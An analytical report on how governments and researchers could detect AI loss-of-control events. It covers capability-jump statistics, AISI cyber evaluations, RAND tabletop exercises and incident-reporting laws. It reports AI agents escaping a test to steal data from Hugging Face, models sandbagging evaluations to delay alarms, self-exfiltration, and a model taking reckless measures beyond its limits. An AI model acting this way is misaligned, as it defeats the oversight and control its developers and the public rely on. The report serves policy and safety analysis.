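An analyst who kept a running total might have had a partial warning even earlier. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* describes Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, as already a notable jump in hacking ability. If Opus 4.6 had scored *z* = 2.3, *S* would have been 1.8 before Mythos Preview arrived, and a single model scoring 2.8 would then have set off the alarm.

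### When the trend itself gets steeper

These methods need a trend to compare with, and the general trend in AI has changed. METR's best-known measure is the time horizon. METR estimates how long a human expert would need for each of a large set of tasks, most of them in software. It then fits a curve to each model's success rate, as METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, and the model's time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

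*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, METR, 2026) found that time horizons are now doubling about every 3.6 months, with public models reaching up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks. At that pace, time horizons grow about tenfold per year (2^(12/3.6) ≈ 10), compared with 3.3-fold under METR's earlier estimate of a doubling every seven months.

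A change of slope is hard to see at first. One month after a switch from the slower pace to the faster one, models would be only about 10% above the old line, well within the noise. After a year they would be three times as high as the line. Once analysts accept the new slope, they have to refit the line, or every later model will look like a jump. But if they refit too readily, they will treat a real jump as part of the trend, much as Israeli analysts in 1973 used earlier exercises to explain a much larger build-up.

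How long a new slope will last is also uncertain. *METR Time Horizons*, an online analysis from early 2026, predicted that progress would return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, but by November it had not. Epoch AI looked for acceleration on several measures and found it on three, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. It had too little early data on another measure to detect a break reliably.

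Measurement has become harder at the same time. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that Opus 4.6 had an estimated time horizon of about 12 hours in March, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra attributes the wide interval to a test that the model had nearly exhausted. The top of the interval is 12.5 times the bottom, or 3.6 doublings. That is 13 months of progress at the current pace, so a seven-month jump could easily fall within the interval.

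METR has since added longer tasks, but calibrating them takes a lot of skilled work. Having two experts attempt each of 50 tasks that take 30 hours would require 3,000 hours. Where no human has completed a task, METR has to estimate the time. The blog post *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzes the data to see how much such uncertainty matters. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The pace of progress is therefore much better established than any one model's horizon, which is needed to recognize a jump.

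Some abilities barely have an established trend to compare a jump against. METR also asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff judged none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such hard-to-check tasks to remain difficult to establish. A jump in judgment or planning might therefore go unnoticed for longer than one in coding.

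Test scores can also overstate what a model does in real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared forecasts based on benchmarks with figures on work inside two AI companies. The forecast length of tasks that models complete 80% of the time was 33 times what OpenAI observed and 41 times what Google observed. This is a good reason not to predict damage directly from a jump in scores. Hacking may be partly an exception, because an attacker can check right away whether an attack has worked, in a test or on a real network.

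### A test that was supposed to last longer

The next sudden change in hacking ability came within eight months. After Mythos Preview completed the simulated attack on a weakly defended network in April, AISI built harder simulations. The hardest, Zero Energy, took five months to design, build and secure. It simulates a well-protected company network, and its designers did not deliberately leave a way in.

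AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models broke in on every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Constantin (2026) gives the details in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*.

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
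| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had "expected this range to hold for a lot longer". His surprise is informative because the people who built the test had formed their expectation before they saw the results. The models also formed hypotheses, ran experiments and repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen on its earlier networks.

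A rise from no successes to all successes does not show how much a model has improved. A model that can do nine-tenths of an attack still fails every time, so a modest gain can raise its success rate from zero to 100%. The test is also now of little use as a pass-or-fail measure, and time and cost are better for tracking further change. GPT-6.2 Astra was about 2.8 times as fast as GPT-6 Astra and 2.6 times as cheap, a difference that the success rates do not show.

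The conditions favored the attacker. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. But GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt at the same test, so these conditions alone do not explain the results.

Government specialists recognized the change in GPT-6.2 Astra faster than they had with Mythos Preview. AISI tested the model from November 10 to 13, so the specialists knew about the change before OpenAI launched the model to customers. AISI published the results on December 1.

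### What can hide a jump

Early outside testing still depends on the developer giving access to the model. A company can use a model internally for weeks before anyone else tests it, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, and during that time the only measurements are the company's own. In the system card, Anthropic tracked progress with an internal version of Epoch AI's index, which outsiders could not recalculate from public scores.

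Outside reviewers with special access are a partial remedy. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR studied how much AI was speeding up AI research at the company. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR found that capabilities had been advancing about twice as fast since October 2025 as before, with a range of about 1.3 to 3 times. METR was free to state its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to protect information that could help other developers. Outsiders therefore learned that the pace had changed but could not check why.

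Setting a threshold in advance did not settle whether Anthropic had crossed it. Anthropic's policy defines "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI" as progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, with AI plausibly the cause. In early November, the company told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) read METR's assessment as showing that Anthropic had already crossed it. Cotra had not worked on the assessment or seen the redacted parts. METR's range extends well above and below a doubling, so the published evidence is compatible with both views.

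A model can also hide a jump by deliberately underperforming in tests. Holding back even part of its ability could delay an alarm under the cumulative-sum rule. In the earlier example, a model that was really 7 points above the trend had *z* = 2.8. If it held back 3 points, testers would measure *z* = 1.6, and *S* would rise by only 1.1. Two such models would bring *S* to 2.2 instead of 4.6, and the alarm would come with the fourth model instead of the second.

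To check whether a model is underperforming on purpose, METR has relied partly on the model's written reasoning. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes using AI to review GPT-5's reasoning, which helped METR conclude that the model was probably not doing so. METR also had OpenAI answer a checklist about whether the results could be misleading. Reviewing a model's reasoning is most useful when the model writes openly about what it is doing, as OpenAI's agents did in July.

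### Whether a jump is itself a loss of control

A capability jump alone is not a loss-of-control event. Mythos Preview could become much better at writing exploits while staying within its authorized limits, and Anthropic could still restrict access to it or switch it off. The jump made such an event more likely in two ways. A model that is better at hacking is more likely to escape if it tries. People also tend to trust a more capable model with more. Anthropic considered Mythos Preview its most reliable and best-aligned model so far, and often gave it wider permissions and less frequent supervision than earlier models. In rare cases, the model took reckless measures to finish a difficult task.

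A jump should therefore change how people read other warning signs. In the first base-rate example, 1 run in 10,000 led to an event, and 0.9% of the monitor's alarms were real. If a jump raised the rate to 3 in 10,000 and the monitor's error rates stayed the same, 2.8% of its alarms would be real. Responses that were not worthwhile before might become worthwhile, even though the individual alarm was no different.

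A capability jump should also prompt people to review safeguards chosen for weaker models. AISI called Mythos Preview a step up in hacking, and about three months later, in a July test, AISI let the more capable Mythos 5 onto the open internet.

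## How governments would find out: exercises and reporting deadlines

AISI learned what GPT-6.2 Astra could do by testing it, but such tests do not show whether any AI system is out of control today. To find that out, a government needs either its own evidence, such as hacked networks and failing power systems, or a report from somebody with access to the AI system's records. Researchers have rehearsed with officials a situation in which the government has to rely on its own evidence. Laws in California, New York and the European Union are meant to provide the reports.

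### Officials facing an unknown attacker

RAND runs a series of exercises called Day After AGI and has held hundreds of them, according to its *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI*. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a loosely defined term for AI that can do any intellectual task at least as well as a person. The exercise closest to a loss-of-control event is called Robot Insurgency. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of it that began in spring 2025.

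In each two-hour run, participants played the senior officials who advise the US president in a national security crisis. Current or former government officials filled 17 of the 50 places, and seven of them had been top-level decision makers. Analysts from RAND and other research organizations filled the rest.

In the first turn, players learned that a huge cyberattack had hit self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems. It had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and there were reports of similar attacks around the world. Nobody knew who was responsible. In the second turn, set a week later, they learned that AI agents had acted on their own. The agents had spread worldwide and begun to take over factories, and they did not communicate.

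Players in all four runs tried to work out who was behind the attack, because the answer changed what they wanted to do.

| Suspected attacker | Response that players favored |
|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and move first against Chinese action elsewhere, for example around Taiwan |
| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition, preferably including China |
| A rogue AI agent | Cooperate quickly with China to lock down networks |

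The United States could hardly mobilize against China while working closely with it. Players therefore looked for steps that made sense whoever was responsible, such as isolating data centers that might be compromised and better protecting critical infrastructure.

A calculation with invented scores shows when it is best to take only those steps and wait for better evidence. Suppose that China and a rogue AI agent are the only suspects, and let *p* be the probability that it was the AI agent. The response that fits the real attacker scores 100, the wrong one scores −100, and waiting scores 60 in either case. Then

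confronting China scores 100(1 − *p*) − 100*p* = 100 − 200*p*, and

cooperating with China scores 100*p* − 100(1 − *p*) = 200*p* − 100.

Confrontation beats waiting only if *p* is below 20%, and cooperation beats waiting only if *p* is above 80%. Waiting becomes less attractive if further attacks are likely. If its score falls to 20, waiting is the best choice only when *p* is between 40% and 60%, so officials would choose confrontation or cooperation on much weaker evidence. Players reacted similarly, and said uncertainty about further attacks would push them toward more aggressive responses.

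They asked for ways to analyze AI models quickly, find out who owned an agent, and tell an accident from a deliberate attack. They also wanted communications that the agents could not have compromised and a channel to China set up in advance. Many pointed out that most AI experts work for private companies. The government would also have to rely on the owners of the affected networks to learn what the agents were doing.

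Players did not know which infrastructure was most exposed or whether the government could shut down only the riskiest machines. In the second turn, every group wanted to strike back at the agents but was unsure how. Their ideas ranged from isolating one data center to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which disable electronics. Two groups discussed what to tell the public and could not agree. Some players thought civilians might have to destroy dangerous machines, while others feared civilians would wreck equipment that the response needed.

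### What such exercises can test

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues thought the Institute for Security and Technology's two tabletop exercises confirmed that policymakers knew little about loss of control. The institute's *Responding to the Unknown* (2025) describes one of them, held at a symposium in Washington on April 8, 2025. Participants played foreign governments and US agencies such as the CIA and the State Department. They received ambiguous intelligence about a possible loss of control at an AI company, then signs of foreign interference and hints that China might have developed AGI. One participant, Peter Huang, said afterward that "there is nothing in place—no plan, no manual".

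European officials had similar trouble. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes sessions in Germany, the Netherlands and France, each with 15 to 20 senior officials. In the misuse scenario, criminals used a fictional government-backed model for cyberattacks. The officials had no agreed thresholds for a national crisis, so they spent time debating what they were facing instead of responding. They also had no independent way to assess the model and had to rely on its developer's account. RAND published these findings on July 1, 2026, ten days before OpenAI's agents first took confidential data from Hugging Face.

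Exercises like these are good at exposing missing plans, contacts and legal powers, but they are much weaker evidence of whether governments would recognize a loss-of-control event. In Robot Insurgency, the organizers revealed the attacker's identity at the start of the second turn, so the players didn't have to work it out. The scenario also began with 26 deaths, whereas the real intrusion of July 2026 injured no one and looked like an ordinary hack. The players were probably more inclined than most officials to suspect AI, since RAND mainly invited people whose work or interests involved it. The Washington participants had studied the institute's research on AI risks just before they played.

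A better test of recognition would keep the same opening but vary the true cause, so that some groups faced a rogue AI agent and others a foreign government. The organizers could then count misses and false alarms. RAND may run a version in which players can quickly identify the attacker, which would help show how much that ability matters.

### What the laws require

All three sets of rules require developers of the most powerful models to report certain incidents.

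| Rules | Deadline | Recipient |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 1, 2026 | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Office of Emergency Services; law enforcement or another public safety agency for the 24-hour report |
| New York's RAISE Act, in force from January 1, 2027 | 72 hours, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
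| EU AI Act and its code of practice | "Without undue delay" under the act; under the code, 2 days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach and longer for some other harms | The European Commission's AI Office |

New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The EU deadlines come from the code of practice, which Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026) describe in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*. The code is voluntary, but companies that don't sign it must show another way that they comply with the EU AI Act.

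The two state laws apply to "critical safety incidents", which they define in nearly the same way. An online summary, *Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, lists four kinds:

- unauthorized access to a model's weights that results in death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk that actually materializes;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury;
- a model's use of deception to get around its developer's controls, outside an evaluation and in a way that increases catastrophic risk.

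A California State Assembly analysis of the state's bill describes catastrophic risks as those that would cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

These triggers depend mostly on harm. If a model copied itself to rented servers and sat idle there, its developer would not have to report a loss of control, because nobody would have been hurt. The deception clause might apply, but only if the model had misled its developer. The EU code fits this case better because it lists self-exfiltration of model weights among serious cybersecurity breaches. A bill introduced in the US Senate in September 2025 has a still broader definition, which, according to Tkeshelashvili and colleagues, would include a system that operates beyond its intended scope or subverts oversight.

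The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) also starts its 15-day reporting deadline when the developer discovers the incident. The deadline therefore limits how long a company can wait to report an event it has recognized, but not how long it can take to recognize one.

### The July intrusion under these rules

SB 53 did not cover the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). The agents injured no one and were taking an evaluation at the time. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, called the gap a mistake. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed a broader bill before he signed SB 53. OpenAI originally opposed the law but asked California to strengthen it in August, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026).

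The public does not know whether OpenAI sent California a report anyway. Nobody can obtain incident reports through a public records request, according to CalMatters (2025), and the versions that legislators receive may omit what companies call trade secrets. The Office of Emergency Services must publish its first annual summary by January 1, 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. Hugging Face, the victim, had reported the attack to law enforcement by July 16, before anyone there knew that OpenAI's agents were behind it.

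Suppose all these rules had been in force and had covered the intrusion. The agents first took confidential data on July 11, and their last recorded action was on July 13. OpenAI says it recognized its role on July 20.

| Deadline | Due date if the clock starts at recognition | Due date if it starts with the first data theft |
|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | July 21 | July 12 |
| 72 hours | July 23 | July 14 |
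| 5 days | July 25 | July 16 |
| 15 days | August 4 | July 26 |

OpenAI announced its role on July 21, eight days after the attack ended, and so met even the shortest deadline. A shorter deadline would have made no difference, because nearly all of the delay came before recognition.

A different reporting trigger might have helped. On June 27, OpenAI's staff found agents using a shared server to reach other parts of the company's network. If a law had required a report within 72 hours of discovering an AI system outside its authorized limits, OpenAI would have had to notify a government office by June 30, 11 days before the first data theft. But the staff would have had to recognize the activity as reportable, and they had decided that the test could continue.

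The European Commission was slower still. Its power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models began only on August 2. OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily handed over documents, but the AI Office judged them insufficient and sent formal requests for information (Euronews, cited in Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). Three months after the summer's announcements, the Commission still wanted to know more about the break-ins, including whether they had affected any organization based in the EU (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

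Stanciuc cites a Bloomberg report that formal investigations could open in December or January. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that officials were assessing the companies' replies. The AI Act exempts research, and lawyers disagree about whether that exemption covers tests that agents break out of. If it does, EU reporting duties may not apply to testing, where most of the summer's known incidents began.

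### What response plans assume about detection

Somani and colleagues found in 2025 that detection depended on tests before release and on monitoring by developers, with little independent checking. Openly available models were even harder to monitor because anyone can run and change them unobserved. They recommended that governments agree on criteria for detection, track computing resources, protect whistleblowers and consider mandatory reporting. California has since adopted reporting and whistleblower protections, but the reports come from developers, so a state office will usually learn only what a developer has already noticed.

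Ross Gruetzemacher's *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* argues that a response should work even when detection and verification are poor. That is reasonable for what the paper calls circuit breakers, automatic cutoffs that people can quickly reset. They cause little disruption, so even a small probability of a real event justifies using them. But for the worst deliberate takeovers, the paper considers shutting down power grids and accepting catastrophic side effects. No government should do that on weak evidence, and the paper also calls for continued verification to support such steps. Responders would also need to know whether the loss of control was accidental or deliberate, since the paper prescribes different measures for each.

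It also suggests in a footnote that catastrophic events may often be easier to detect than lesser ones. This is probably true once the damage is visible, but by then the less disruptive responses may no longer work.

Zhang and colleagues build on China's emergency system, which already covers earthquakes and epidemics and has four phases: prevention, monitoring, response and recovery. They propose that developers regularly test models for dangerous abilities and commit in advance to safeguards for each level of ability. They compare these tests to the seismic monitoring behind earthquake warnings. The comparison is too generous because the tests measure only what a model could do, while seismometers detect earthquakes that have already begun.

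Zhang and colleagues also suggest that companies that rent out computing power, with help from the authorities, watch their data centers for signs of a rogue AI system copying itself. This monitoring would not depend on the developer noticing anything. The researchers acknowledge that their approach works best against risks that people can anticipate and measure.

### Whether faster mandatory reporting would help

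The best argument for mandatory reporting is that different organizations hold different pieces of the evidence, and voluntary disclosure lets each decide whether to share what it has. Hugging Face had the traces of the attack, and OpenAI had the records that explained them. An office that received reports from both could have compared them before July 20. An early report can also prompt others to look, as OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to do.

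However, reports filed quickly often contain first guesses, which can be wrong. If OpenAI had filed a report on July 6, it would probably have described a flaw in another company's software, because that is what its staff then thought the problem was. An official who read the report would have had little reason to worry about the models.

The number of reports depends heavily on what companies are required to report. In a lawsuit filed on November 16, California alleged that OpenAI told the attorney general's office it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). If six companies each reported 80 such cases a year, an office would receive about nine a week, which one specialist could handle at two hours each. But if the six had to report every alert of moderate severity, and each had seven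 a day, as OpenAI's monitor produced in early 2026, the office would receive 42 a day. Reading them would take 84 hours a day, mostly spent on harmless cases, and the serious ones would be easy to miss.

The people who read the reports also need to understand them, but California sends them to an emergency agency and New York to a financial regulator, and AI incidents were not the main work of either. A company may soon have to report one incident to both states and to Brussels, on three different timetables, while its staff are still trying to stop it. The law firm Davis Polk notes that New York can reduce the duplication by accepting federal rules as an alternative standard.

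Legal caution could make the reports less useful. OpenAI's statement about the 80 cases is now part of a lawsuit against it, and other companies may decide to disclose less as a result. A deadline that starts at discovery also gives lawyers a reason to delay calling something an incident. To reduce these concerns, the EU code states that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. But the lawsuit also alleges that OpenAI answered subpoenas mostly with public information and redacted documents. If that is true, companies may withhold details even under legal pressure, and a reporting law would need penalties large enough to deter them. Zhang and colleagues put the maximum civil penalty at $1 million in California and $3 million in New York, for repeat violations.

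A short first notice followed by a fuller report would ease several of these problems if the notice contained the right facts. New York will require the date, the reason the incident qualifies, a brief description and whether the incident involved internal use of the model, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. It will also accept reports from the public, so a victim like Hugging Face could file one. The stolen credentials and the server's name eventually linked OpenAI to the attack, but none of the four required items would have done so.
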